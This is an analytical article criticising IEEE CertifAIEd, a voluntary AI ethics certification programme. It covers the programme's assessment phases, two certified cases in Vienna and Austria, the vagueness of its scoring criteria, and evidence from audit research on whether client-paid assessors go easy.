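# Criticism of IEEE CertifAIEd and voluntary AI ethics certification

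## How CertifAIEd works and what critics object to

IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary programme that certifies products built on artificial intelligence (AI) against a set of ethical criteria. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a worldwide professional body, runs it through its standards-writing arm, the IEEE Standards Association. A company that passes may display the certification mark, and its product goes on a public register.

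Schemes like this exist because buyers cannot see how a developer built or tested an AI system. Some qualities, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, stay hidden from outsiders however long they use it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a review of seven early schemes, describes certification as a way to narrow the gap between what developers and outsiders know. Someone who has examined the product attests that it meets stated criteria, and outsiders rely on that attestation.

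IEEE sorts its criteria into four suites, which IEEE (2021) defines. The transparency suite concerns the values embedded in a design and openness about the choices behind it. The accountability suite starts from the premise that people and organisations remain responsible for what an autonomous system does. The algorithmic bias suite is meant to prevent systematic errors that create unfair outcomes, and the privacy suite is meant to protect the private sphere of individuals, groups and communities. Within a suite, IEEE looks for "drivers" that help the quality in question and "inhibitors" that hinder it, as IEEE (2022) explains for accountability. An early version of the accountability suite had human oversight as a driver and rubber-stamping as an inhibitor.

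### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

The programme grew out of the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), which IEEE launched in October 2018. Its founding members included Saidot.ai and the consultancy Accenture, according to IEEE's announcement. By March 2020 an expert group had finished criteria for transparency, accountability and bias, and IEEE (2020) was inviting companies and governments to try them out. IEEE also promised a service for that autumn with both "consultation and a quality mark". This combination of advice and judgement is relevant to the later complaint about paid auditors.

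IEEE then added the privacy suite. In November 2021 it announced that the City of Vienna had become the first city to earn the mark, for an email-sorting system at a city-owned utility. Dietmar Schabus, the utility's data scientist who wrote up the pilot, had already praised the ECPAIS programme in IEEE's press release of March 2020.

IEEE now sells two main certifications, a professional one for individuals and a product one for organisations. It has also added teaching licences for universities and a licensing scheme for assessors. IEEE's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) describes a further branch, which covers AI products for children.

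IEEE's descriptions of what the product certification examines are not quite consistent. On its main product page, IEEE says the mark attests that the system itself conforms to ethical criteria, but on its European site it describes an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation. A well-governed project can still produce a biased system, and a buyer probably cares about the system.

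### The four phases

An undated IEEE flyer gives the fullest short account of the process. IEEE trains and authorises individual assessors to profile an AI system and assess it against the criteria. A certifying body then reviews the finished assessment and decides whether to grant the mark. The authorisation comes from IEEE itself, unlike accreditation, in which an outside authority checks that a certification body is competent and impartial.

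In the first phase, the enquiry, an assessor meets the applicant to discuss goals, budget, timing and staff. The applicant describes the product and how it works, and the two agree on the project's scope. Nobody evaluates the product at this point, but the agreed scope limits what any later certificate can mean.

The next step, ethics profiling, rates which ethical values a system could harm, and this determines which criteria apply. The assessor works with the applicant, who knows the system, to agree on which values are affected and how much the product affects people, society and the environment. In the Vienna pilot, described by the applicant in an account IEEE published, a low-risk rating reduced the work to part of one suite. IEEE's experts did the rating there, but the process in the flyer gives the applicant a say. An applicant who wants a short assessment therefore has some reason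 to argue for a low rating, and the assessor has to resist if the facts do not support it.

In the third phase, assessment, the assessor gives the applicant the criteria that the profile calls for. The applicant then does most of the work, collecting and submitting evidence that the product meets each criterion. The assessor explains what the criteria require and comments on the evidence. At the end, the applicant submits a Case for Ethics, which sets out its evidence for each criterion.

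All the evidence in this phase comes from the applicant, and IEEE's outline includes no step in which the assessor independently tests the system. Cihon and colleagues recommend that qualified independent assessors use their own evidence as well as the applicant's paperwork, because an applicant may mislead them. They also recommend repeated assessment, so that the certificate stays accurate when the system changes.

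In the last phase, certification and mark, a certifier conducts what IEEE calls an "independent and comprehensive review" of the Case for Ethics and related material, and writes a report that may suggest improvements. The certifier then decides whether to issue the certificate, grant the mark and add the product to the register. The certifier does not have to be IEEE. Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of the Standards Association, told Emerj that outside bodies would do the verifying. In 2024, the testing company TÜV SÜD assessed and certified Digicust's software.

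Formally, the person who coaches the applicant through the criteria does not grant the mark. This separation is a real safeguard but an imperfect one, because the two roles may share a pool of people. IEEE says in a flyer for prospective assessors that certifiers can also use assessors to support the certification process.

Buyers cannot tell from the CertifAIEd logo which of the four suites a product passed. An assessment may cover any subset of them, and IEEE's current process awards a single mark to a product that has met the criteria "relevant" to it. ECPAIS had set out to define a series of marks, and Cihon and colleagues urged separate ones for transparency, accountability and bias.

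### Three credentials that look alike

The CertifAIEd name appears on people as well as products, and on products that IEEE has not certified.

To be certified, a person must have at least one year of experience using AI at work, take a course and pass an exam. The credential lasts three years and is renewable. It covers the holder's knowledge of IEEE's framework, not any product the holder has built or sold, and it doesn't make the holder an assessor. IEEE's register of professionals has more than 200 entries, but only about twenty have a "yes" in any of the columns for assessor credentials and advanced skills.

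A certified product has gone through all four phases and carries the certification mark. Most of the argument about CertifAIEd concerns this credential.

A product with the "Assessed with" logo has had much less scrutiny than a certified one. A licensed assessor gives the system what IEEE calls "a basic review" and submits it for listing on a separate register. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements of certification, and presents them as an intermediate step between no audit and certification. A company can later pay to upgrade.

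The two logos are easy to confuse. Both carry the CertifAIEd name, and "assessed" and "certified" mean nearly the same thing to most people outside the field. IEEE adds to the confusion by listing, among the benefits of the lesser logo, that it "proves company dedication to ethical AI", which is a strong claim for a basic review to support. IEEE's wording is also inconsistent, as its overview page calls the logo "Assessed by".

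### Five objections

Ethics-washing means using ethical language or symbols to look responsible, or to ward off regulation, without a matching change in conduct. Cihon and colleagues warn that a firm can adopt a scheme's criteria symbolically, getting the label without changing its practices.

Critics object that auditors who depend on certification fees have a reason not to turn customers away. Cihon and colleagues call this a "moral hazard" in a planned Danish data ethics label, for which a single fee-funded organisation would set the criteria, review applications and perform audits.

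Vague criteria let the result depend on who does the scoring. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan et al., 2023), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that the scoring scale for accountability appeared "subjective and up to individual evaluators".

A label with low uptake is useless for comparing products, because a buyer will rarely find two that carry it. Cihon and colleagues reported that nobody had yet applied to the AI certification scheme that Malta's government launched in summer 2020.

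Critics worry that enforcement is weak because a voluntary scheme has no power over firms that stay out and little over firms that join and then lapse. Cihon and colleagues note that third-party certification can fall short in practice on both assessment and enforcement, and they argue that failing an assessment should have serious consequences for the applicant.

### How much of this names CertifAIEd

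Four of those five objections come from one article, where they mostly concern other schemes or certification in general. Little commentary mentions CertifAIEd or ECPAIS by name.

Cihon and colleagues give ECPAIS one short subsection in an article published in one of IEEE's own journals. They wrote it in 2021, when IEEE was still building the programme and had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications. They thought the programme would need to either create consumer demand or require audits. They also thought IEEE should develop expertise in certifying whole systems, which as far as they knew it had never done. They declined to give a conclusive verdict. Their evidence for all seven schemes they covered came from public documents and three interviews. They support the idea of certification, arguing that an accurate scheme could reduce ethics-washing.

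The Joint Research Centre's review is the most detailed criticism that names CertifAIEd. Its reviewers read the actual criteria, which IEEE gave them, but only the three suites of December 2019, before the privacy suite existed. They assessed whether the documents could support the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. They added that the CertifAIEd process, which IEEE released after they had finished, could address many of their points.

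Beyond these two, there is little to rely on. IAPP's *Should we create a certification for AI ethics?*, a commentary for privacy professionals prompted by ECPAIS, opens by asking whether anyone should certify AI ethics at all. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) lists "enforcement gaps" among the problems with IEEE certification and gives high uptake figures without a source. The same passage ends with "Let me know if you need adjustments to specific sections", evidently left over from a chatbot, so it should not be used as evidence for or against the certification.

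Other work concerns AI certification generally. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) stresses that reviewers can check ordinary software line by line, but developers of machine-learning systems often do not write the logical rules themselves. It also says that standards bodies, including IEEE, have "yet to fully establish a certification process". Vienna had received the CertifAIEd mark more than three years earlier, so the remark is best read as referring to certification under the AI Act.

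General criticism of this sort still matters because it targets voluntary participation and evidence supplied by applicants, and CertifAIEd has both. But it is only a reason to check whether CertifAIEd has a given fault, and that check has not yet been done.

### IEEE's case for the programme

IEEE does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Its case has to come from slides, press releases and promotional pages.

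The main argument for certification is that companies struggle to demonstrate ethical qualities to a market without a recognised scheme, and that small and mid-size companies cannot afford the ethics expertise that large ones can. In 2021, IEEE also presented the mark as something organisations could earn "in the absence of or as a complement to" enforced regulation. In a slide presentation for IEEE, Neppel (2022) listed as benefits independent scrutiny, the identification of strengths and shortfalls, and a way for an organisation to demonstrate its duty of care. Neppel also presented the variable length of an assessment as a virtue, because it keeps effort proportionate to risk. It is fair to examine an email sorter less closely than a hiring tool, provided the risk is rated honestly.

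IEEE's marketing is less careful. The first benefit listed in its flyer is that certification helps a company "project an image of responsibility". That wording is unfortunate for a scheme open to the charge of ethics-washing, though a flyer for prospective customers is bound to mention reputation. IEEE also promotes the mark as preparation for the AI Act. It may well be useful preparation, but it does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the Act. As Soler Garrido and colleagues explain, that presumption comes from harmonised standards. European standards bodies, which do not include IEEE, write these standards at the Commission's request, and the standards take effect once the EU's Official Journal cites them.

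IEEE's *Why the Consideration of Ethical AI Matters* makes the boldest claim, that certified organisations "experience fewer AI-related incidents". Supporting it would require comparing certified organisations with similar uncertified ones and ruling out the possibility that the organisations that applied were already more careful.

Programme documents cannot settle a question like that. They are good evidence of IEEE's rules and intentions, such as the requirement that a certifier review every Case for Ethics before a product gets the mark. They don't show how often certifiers have refused a Case, how hard assessors press for better evidence, or whether any applicant has received a higher risk rating from profiling than it wanted.

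## Are the criteria vague? Two certified systems and an official review

Vagueness is the easiest of the five charges to check, because IEEE has published the top level of its criteria, official reviewers have read an early version of the lower levels, and one applicant has described in detail how it answered them.

### An email sorter in Vienna

The applicant was Wiener Stadtwerke, Vienna's city-owned utility group. Its data scientist, Dietmar Schabus, described the procedure step by step in an article for the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). The article is the fullest public account of a CertifAIEd certification.

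Wien Energie, an energy supplier in the Wiener Stadtwerke group, receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Someone used to skim each one and put it in one of about 15 categories, which determined the team that would handle it. This took under 30 seconds an email but filled one person's working day. The group built a classifier to do the sorting and trained it on several hundred thousand emails that staff had sorted by hand. A member of staff still reads every email and writes the reply, so a sorting mistake probably does little more than delay the reply.

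For the certification, Wiener Stadtwerke first explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts. The panel then rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, including dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, in concrete situations at the company. The ratings indicated that the overall risk was low and that accountability was the most relevant of the four suites. Because the risk was low, the panel used only part of that suite.

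That part still contained 43 criteria, each with a brief definition. Some were technical, such as analysing errors and mitigating false positives, and others concerned the organisation, such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". Wiener Stadtwerke had to supply evidence for every criterion. It gathered system documentation, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers and organisation charts into a 150-page Case for Ethics. The experts commented on how far the company had met each criterion and what it could improve, and confirmed that the Case justified certification.

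This was a lot of work for an email sorter, and a company that had never analysed its classifier's errors would have struggled to produce the evidence. The low rating also looks right, since people read every message anyway.

But the Vienna certification did not use separate suites for bias, privacy or transparency. The panel did consider discrimination when it rated the risks, but Wiener Stadtwerke never had to work through the bias criteria. Those might have led someone to ask whether the classifier misroutes emails in imperfect German more often than others, so that immigrants wait longer for an answer. The privacy criteria might have led someone to ask what happens to the customer emails in the training data, though European data protection law covers that anyway. Some of the 43 accountability criteria may touch on bias, privacy or transparency, but Schabus does not say whether any did.

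IEEE's publicity hid these limits. Its press release announcing Vienna's mark described all four suites but didn't mention the email classifier, or that the panel had used part of one suite. It also quoted Peter Weinelt, a deputy director general, who said that "data security and data protection must be at the forefront" and gave this as the reason for having "our program ethically certified". IEEE still displays that quotation on its main programme page. A reader would conclude from it that IEEE had assessed the system against its privacy criteria, which it had not.

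Schabus is also not neutral, since he was describing his own employer's success with his own system. He concluded that the framework gives enough scrutiny to protect the people affected, which an applicant is not well placed to judge. IEEE also had a stake in the result, because this was the programme's first real-world test. *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022), a set of conference slides on AI in public administration, shows that the IEEE panel led the risk rating, the choice of suite and the final evaluation. Neither account mentions an outside certifier.

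The case is therefore good evidence of how much work an applicant does, but it doesn't show much about how strict the assessment is. Schabus gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier passed comfortably or barely. A reader who was considering the framework commented under the article to ask for the full report and the lists of 26 values and 43 criteria.

### A customs tool in Austria

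Far less is public about Digicust, an Austrian startup that automates customs clearance. The main source is a press text by its certifier, TÜV SÜD, which Digicust posted on its website. The certification process took about a year, ended in summer 2024, and covered both technical and ethical features. TÜV SÜD gives no risk rating, scores or number of criteria. It says the assessment "considers criteria such as" accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency, so it is unclear whether Digicust had to satisfy all four suites or only some of them.

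Philipp Coution, who carried out the audit, said the certification highlighted Digicust's goal of an application that is "demonstrably fairer". The press text gives no point of comparison and no measure of fairness. This omission is unfortunate because the stakes are probably higher than in Vienna. TÜV SÜD itself says ethical questions matter in customs clearance because unsafe products could otherwise enter the country.

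The press text also makes the criteria look better established than they are through a small error: it traces them to IEEE 7000-2021, a formal IEEE standard for ethical system design. Soler Garrido and colleagues date the first three suites to December 2019 and that standard to June 2021, so IEEE could have drawn on a draft of the standard but not on the finished text.

### One criterion taken apart

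IEEE has published a specification for each suite, but these cover only the top level of criteria, and the transparency suite has three levels. IEEE says its transparency specification "is NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", meaning that it did not go through the consensus process IEEE uses for standards.

The specification starts by defining ethical transparency as "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency" together with the satisfaction of "a framework of expectations", which is close to circular. The examples in the definition include "intimacies", which would make more sense in a definition of privacy. The first criterion also introduces its demands as "privacy" requirements, presumably because someone copied the text from another suite.

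The criterion called "Awareness of AIS interaction" is one of the more concrete ones. (AIS stands for autonomous intelligent system.) It has three mandatory requirements:

- Users must know what type of product they are dealing with, including whether it contains an AI element.
- They must be able to opt out.
- They must be able to challenge a decision by the system "effectively and efficiently".

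To satisfy these, the applicant submits evidence such as "reasonable and proportionate information" for users, a notice before use, a way for users to acknowledge it, an option to speak to a human, and a procedure for challenging decisions. The assessor then gives a score from 1 to 5.

Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot and discloses this only in its terms and conditions, which IEEE lists as an acceptable way to inform users. One assessor could accept that and give the shop a 3, which is a pass. Another could object that hardly anyone reads terms and conditions, so most users won't be aware of the chatbot, and give it a 2. The text would support either score. A quick test with real users would resolve the disagreement, but IEEE's list of evidence for this criterion doesn't include one and only requires the applicant to show that a notice exists.

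The phrase "effectively and efficiently" has the same problem. IEEE sets no time limit for handling a challenge and does not ask how often challenges succeed.

Even the criterion's scope is uncertain. IEEE says the criterion aims to make people aware when they are dealing with a system that "a reasonable person might confuse for a human being", but its first requirement applies to any product with an AI element. Nobody would mistake Wien Energie's email sorter for a person, so the stated aim doesn't apply to it, yet the requirement means the company should tell customers that software sorts their emails.

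A product usually passes with a 3, which means it "meets baseline requirements". IEEE says an element with a particularly strong risk may need a higher score, but doesn't say how much higher or who decides. In the accountability specification, IEEE allows each requirement to have its own "bespoke" units and scale. A 4 means that the product "sustains" baseline requirements, and IEEE doesn't explain how that differs from meeting them. It also doesn't say whether the whole application fails if the product scores a 2 on one criterion.

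Some criteria are more precise. "Confidence in system behavior" requires the developer to log the outcome for every input and periodically send the logs to a central server for audit. Two competent assessors should agree on whether a company does that. Yet IEEE describes the aim of this criterion as "complete confidence in total system behavior", which no developer of a machine-learning system could honestly claim to have. One mandatory requirement reads, in full, "Presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", but the matching evidence is an absence of court cases. IEEE surely means the absence. Even so, an absence of court cases doesn't show that a firm is open with its users, since it may just have very few users.

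The accountability suite has a criterion against ethics-washing. A company must have an ethics policy that it can implement, measure and communicate, and its board must discuss ethics regularly. These requirements are sensible, but the evidence for them is weaker. It includes organisation charts, annual reports and board minutes, all of which a company that only wanted to look ethical could produce. IEEE also lists questionnaires from business partners and other third parties, which would be harder to fake.

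Assessors have more detail to work from than the public does. The overall score aggregates "sublevel goals" that the published specifications leave out. Most of Vienna's 43 criteria must have come from those lower levels, because the accountability suite has only eight top-level goals. The assessment may therefore be less vague than the published text.

The public still can't work out which requirements a given product faces. IEEE labels each requirement with the level of impact at which it applies, but all those in the transparency specification are labelled low-impact and all those in the accountability specification high-impact. Read literally, these labels would exempt a low-risk system like Vienna's from every published accountability requirement, including the one to keep adequate records, though IEEE probably didn't intend that.

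### The Joint Research Centre's review

Soler Garrido and colleagues read the three ECPAIS suites of 2019, including the criteria below the top level, which the public cannot see. Two experts assessed each document independently with the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a joint verdict. They graded general qualities such as maturity by colour, with a comment on each, and scored how well the suite covered individual requirements of the draft AI Act. A score of 1 meant that a suite covered the relevant article fully and in ideal detail. The score roughly multiplies breadth by depth, so covering half of an article in half the ideal detail would earn about 0.25.

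| Requirement in the draft AI Act | Accountability suite | Transparency suite | Bias suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Record keeping | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Human oversight | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 0.25 | 0.25 | not scored |
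| Quality management | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

These scores are unfairly low if read as marks for quality. IEEE wrote the suites before the Commission proposed the Act, and nobody should expect a transparency suite to do well on data governance. The reviewers warn against relying on the scores alone and say that any substantial match with the Act should count as very positive.

Some of the scores are still hard to excuse. Bias in AI systems often comes from the data, yet the bias suite got only 0.25 on the data requirement, and the reviewers called data "relatively underrepresented for an assessment suite on bias". IEEE's draft standard on algorithmic bias, which they reviewed at the same time, got 0.60 on the same requirement.

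The reviewers addressed vagueness more directly in their written comments. They found that IEEE often described the evidence in the transparency suite in abstract terms such as "appropriate", "adequate", "be mindful of" and "right mechanism". As with accountability, they thought the score could depend largely on the individual assessor. They also thought the suite was partly out of date, with too little on whether people can understand how a model produces its outputs.

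The reviewers considered about half of the accountability criteria repetitive, abstract, unspecific or not directly applicable to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The more detailed content was in the third-level criteria, but many of these were "instructive", IEEE's term for recommended rather than mandatory. At least for the 2019 version, this weakens the defence that the lower levels make up for the loose wording at the top, because the mandatory criteria remain vague if an assessor can treat the more precise ones as advice.

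The bias suite did better on context. It prompts developers to consider, in useful detail, who might be affected and how social and legal differences between groups matter. It was weaker on measurement, where the reviewers wanted guidance on how to choose a bias metric and where to set the threshold for intervening. They also suggested specific evidence, such as confusion matrices, which tabulate a classifier's correct and incorrect outputs by category.

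They also credited IEEE with asking for evidence that resembles the technical documentation the Act would require, and they thought assessors could feasibly verify the items that the accountability suite lists as acceptable. They concluded that a well-chosen subset of the criteria could form a basis for assessing high-risk systems under the Act, once it was aligned with the coming standards.

All of this concerns the 2019 texts and a draft of the Act. The reviewers expected IEEE to refine the scoring with experience, and suggested that a future review could cover the complete CertifAIEd material.

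The public specifications give some idea of what IEEE changed, and the changes at the top level don't look sufficient. "Adequate transparency in user documents" is still a mandatory requirement. Under the published transparency requirements, developers don't have to explain individual decisions. The reviewers had also found the assignment of responsibilities unclear, and IEEE now assigns nearly every requirement in the two suites to developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators alike. A regulator therefore has to submit an organisation chart before someone else's product can pass, and the reason for this is unclear.

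IEEE has since worked on newer criteria. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (2024) presents a specification for assessing trustworthy AI that combines CertifAIEd with two other frameworks, one from the German engineering association VDE. A working group is also drafting P8000.1, a formal standard for assessing the trustworthiness of AI, and approved a first draft in April 2026. According to IEEE, the standard's scope includes scoring mechanisms for key principles. The Joint Research Centre had asked for better scoring rules, but the new ones may not replace the scale that CertifAIEd assessors use, and products that already carry the mark earned it under the older criteria.

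### Flexible criteria and "100 percent" conformance

IEEE responds to the charge of vagueness by saying that criteria for every kind of AI system must be flexible. It says in its transparency specification that it leaves out specifics that are not strictly necessary, to preserve "flexibility of implementation within a bounded set of principles". It gives an example in its accountability specification, where an AI chip in a fire alarm needs focused human review when the manufacturer designs and makes it, while a healthcare robot or a system for personnel decisions needs review throughout its life. Any single rule for review would be excessive for the alarm or far too lax for the robot.

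That is a convincing reason to let thresholds vary between products, but a poor reason to leave them unstated. An assessor could write down in advance what a score of 3 requires for a given product, for instance that nine out of ten test users realise they are talking to a machine. IEEE could publish that threshold along with the score. The criteria would stay as flexible as before, and outsiders could see what the product had passed.

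IEEE could also measure how much the result depends on the assessor by comparing two assessors' scores for the same Case for Ethics. The Joint Research Centre took a similar precaution with its own reviewers. Vienna's panel had five members, which would have made a comparison easy, but Schabus does not report how much they agreed.

Jon Labrador of IEEE nevertheless told *IEEE Spectrum*, the institute's magazine, in December 2025 that a product with the mark is "100 percent in conformance". This can mean at most that the product reached the pass mark on every criterion that profiling selected for it. In Vienna, those were 43 accountability criteria. But a customer who hears "100 percent" will probably think IEEE has checked the system for bias and privacy problems and found none.

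IEEE claims much less in the specifications than Labrador does. It warns that certification "cannot cover every potential eventuality" and, without updates, becomes less effective as technology, law and public expectations change.

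## Do assessors paid by the client go easy? Evidence from a field experiment and from audit practice

Loose criteria matter more when the assessor has a reason to be generous. If one honest assessor could give a chatbot a 2 and another could give it a 3, an assessor who wants to please the client can give it a 3 without breaking any rule. Whether CertifAIEd's assessors have such a reason depends on who picks them and who pays them.

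### Where the money goes

IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* lists the 2026 prices for the "Assessed with" logo and for upgrading from it to the certification mark. Only lead assessors, the higher of IEEE's two assessor grades, can take out the licence.

| Payment | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment licence | $999 a year | The lead assessor |
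| Listing on the register of assessed products | $499 a year per assessment | The assessed company |
| Upgrade to full certification | $2,999 once, less the listing fee | The assessed company |

The assessor's fee is missing from this list, and it is probably the largest cost. On its European site, IEEE says only that the price of product certification is "size and scope dependent". In an older FAQ, IEEE SA said it wanted partner organisations to license its materials and sell assessments under "their own pricing, marketing, and resourcing approaches". The assessor also discusses the budget with the client at their first meeting. So the assessor or the assessor's employer almost certainly sets the fee and the client pays it, though IEEE doesn't say this explicitly.

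Assessors also have costs to recover. A non-member pays IEEE $1,448 for the professional exam and self-study course. Assessors then take a further course and need an annual licence, although existing lead assessors could get the first year of the licence free. IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists about 300 authorised assessors, well over a hundred of them at the lead grade. If few companies apply, as critics suspect, these assessors are competing for very little work.

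IEEE also has a financial interest, since it earns more when more products join. It describes the $2,999 as a fee for companies whose product was "assessed and upgraded to full certification", and doesn't say whether a company still pays if the certifier refuses certification. A fee that depended on success would be a bad idea. But these are small sums for an organisation of IEEE's size, and the assessor's incentive is probably more serious.

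### Advising a client and then assessing it

Assessors may sell advice as well as assessments. The services listed in IEEE SA's *Authorized CertifAIEd Assessor* include helping organisations meet the criteria, "independent of an IEEE CertifAIEd assessment". That phrase could mean that assessors must never assess a client they have advised, or only that the advice comes under a separate contract. Under the second reading, an assessor could help a company write its ethics policy and later score that policy. An assessor who then found the policy inadequate would be criticising their own work.

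IEEE SA says in its FAQ that a partner offering both training and assessment should keep the two separate. It does not say the same about consulting, and it invites consultancies to add assessments to the services they already sell.

It also suggests that companies might want authorised assessors in house, which is sensible if the aim is to catch problems early. But the published steps for the "Assessed with" logo do not stop an assessor from submitting an assessment of their own employer's product. IEEE SA also lists "greater choices when it comes to assessments of their own" among the benefits for companies. The agreement that assessors sign with IEEE may well forbid this. If so, IEEE should publish the clause, because buyers have no other way to know.

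The rules for accredited certifiers are clearer. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids certifiers from selling consultancy on those systems. It also sets a normal minimum of two years before someone who advised a client may audit that client.

### How leniency could pay

Suppose a company asks three assessors for quotes. It can't easily judge how thorough each one is, but it can compare prices and ask other firms which assessors were easy to work with. One assessor wants tests with real users, which would cost money and delay the launch. Another will accept a notice in the terms and conditions. The company hires the second assessor, gets its certification mark, and comes back the following year with another product.

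On this account, assessors who ask for less get more work, even if they never lie or think of themselves as lenient. Their leniency doesn't hurt their reputations, because outsiders see neither the Case for Ethics nor the scores.

Some certifiers, however, have a reason to be strict because they need to protect their reputations. TÜV SÜD, which certified Digicust's customs software, tests and inspects products worldwide and has far more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from one small AI client. Some companies may also want a strict assessor so they can find out what is wrong with their product. The best evidence on how these pressures balance comes from factories.

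### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own private auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

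They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again.
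- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The researchers also had engineers re-measure pollution at plants under the old rules to check how truthful the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

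Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop.

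This is strong evidence that paying auditors differently can change what they report. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also doesn't show that CertifAIEd's assessors behave like Gujarat's auditors, who worked in a cheap and thoroughly corrupted market.

### Applying the reforms to AI ethics

IEEE could easily copy two parts of the package. It already has a list of assessors and could assign one to each applicant at random from those with the right language and expertise. It already collects fees from companies, so it could collect the assessment fee too and pay the assessor itself.

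Gujarat's audits, however, were compulsory, and CertifAIEd is voluntary. A plant that disliked its new auditor could not leave, while a software company that dislikes its assigned assessor can give up on the mark or go to a more lenient scheme. The regulator could also close plants down, and the threat of punishment probably explains part of the fall in emissions. The only penalty for failing CertifAIEd is losing the mark.

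Re-checking is harder still. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but no instrument measures whether a company's ethics policy is adequate. If a second assessor gives the policy a 2 where the first gave it a 3, the first may have been lenient or the two may just disagree. Paying assessors for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with the re-checker, and they might do that most safely by giving everything a middling score.

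Still, much of what an applicant submits is factual. A second assessor could check whether the logs exist, whether the button for reaching a human works, or whether the classifier's error rate on fresh data matches the reported one. IEEE could re-check these claims on a random sample of products, provided the second assessor gets the same version of the system. It could also publish the distribution of scores. A cluster at exactly 3, the usual pass mark, would resemble the readings just under Gujarat's limit. It would not prove leniency, since applicants have little reason to keep improving after they pass, but IEEE could use it to decide which assessments to examine.

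Audits of working conditions are a closer parallel to AI ethics certification than chimney emissions tests are, because they also require judgement. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, and when the individual auditor had been to the factory before. The study did not assign payers at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. But the pattern fits the Gujarat results and suggests that the problem persists when auditors have no instrument to read.

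### What AI auditors report about their own work

Research on AI auditors is weaker evidence on leniency because it relies on interviews and surveys. The most relevant study concerns a New York City law that requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers had to work out the meaning themselves, and they disagreed widely about who counted as legitimate. Auditors also had trouble getting data from the companies.

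This happened under a law that made audits compulsory. CertifAIEd's assessors have less leverage, because they depend on the client for evidence and the client is free to withdraw.

For *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people about ethics audits in general. They found that the audits roughly followed the stages of a financial audit but were weak on external reporting and on involving the people affected. Companies wanted audits mainly because of regulation and reputation, and a client that mainly wants to protect its reputation has little reason to want an auditor who finds many problems.

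For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic audits and interviewed ten. The paper recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings, and some formal evaluation of auditors, possibly accreditation.

None of these studies measured how often auditors pass a product that should fail, and none is about CertifAIEd. An auditor who had gone easy on a client would be unlikely to tell an interviewer. The studies support the view that independence is poorly defined and that access to evidence is a problem, but they don't show how large the resulting error is.

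### Does the certifier solve the problem?

IEEE's supporters can reply that a separate certifier decides whether to grant the mark. Assessors have a reason to be careful if they know a competent outsider will read the file, and the certifier may spot missing evidence or a weak argument.

How much this helps depends partly on who the certifier is. In the Digicust case, TÜV SÜD both assessed and certified the software. It may have given the two jobs to different people, but they would still have worked for the same company, which had a reason to please the client. Vienna's certification doesn't help settle the question, because IEEE ran it as a joint pilot with the applicant.

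IEEE doesn't say who pays an outside certifier either. The $2,999 upgrade fee may cover the review, but at $200 an hour it would pay for only about 15 hours, enough to read a file like Vienna's 150-page Case with some care but not to test a system. If the certifier charges separately, the client presumably pays that bill as well.

The bigger weakness is that the certifier, like the assessor, relies on the client's evidence. IEEE SA's *AI Ethics Certification* says the certifier also sees "related material", but this probably comes from the client or the assessor. IEEE doesn't mention the certifier running any tests. In Gujarat, a second person reading the auditors' reports would have seen readings just under the limit and approved them. The engineers caught the false reports because they remeasured at the plants.

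IEEE nevertheless sells the mark as "trusted, independent validation". On its product page, IEEE calls the same process a "collaboration" between the client's developers and its own authorised experts, which seems more accurate.

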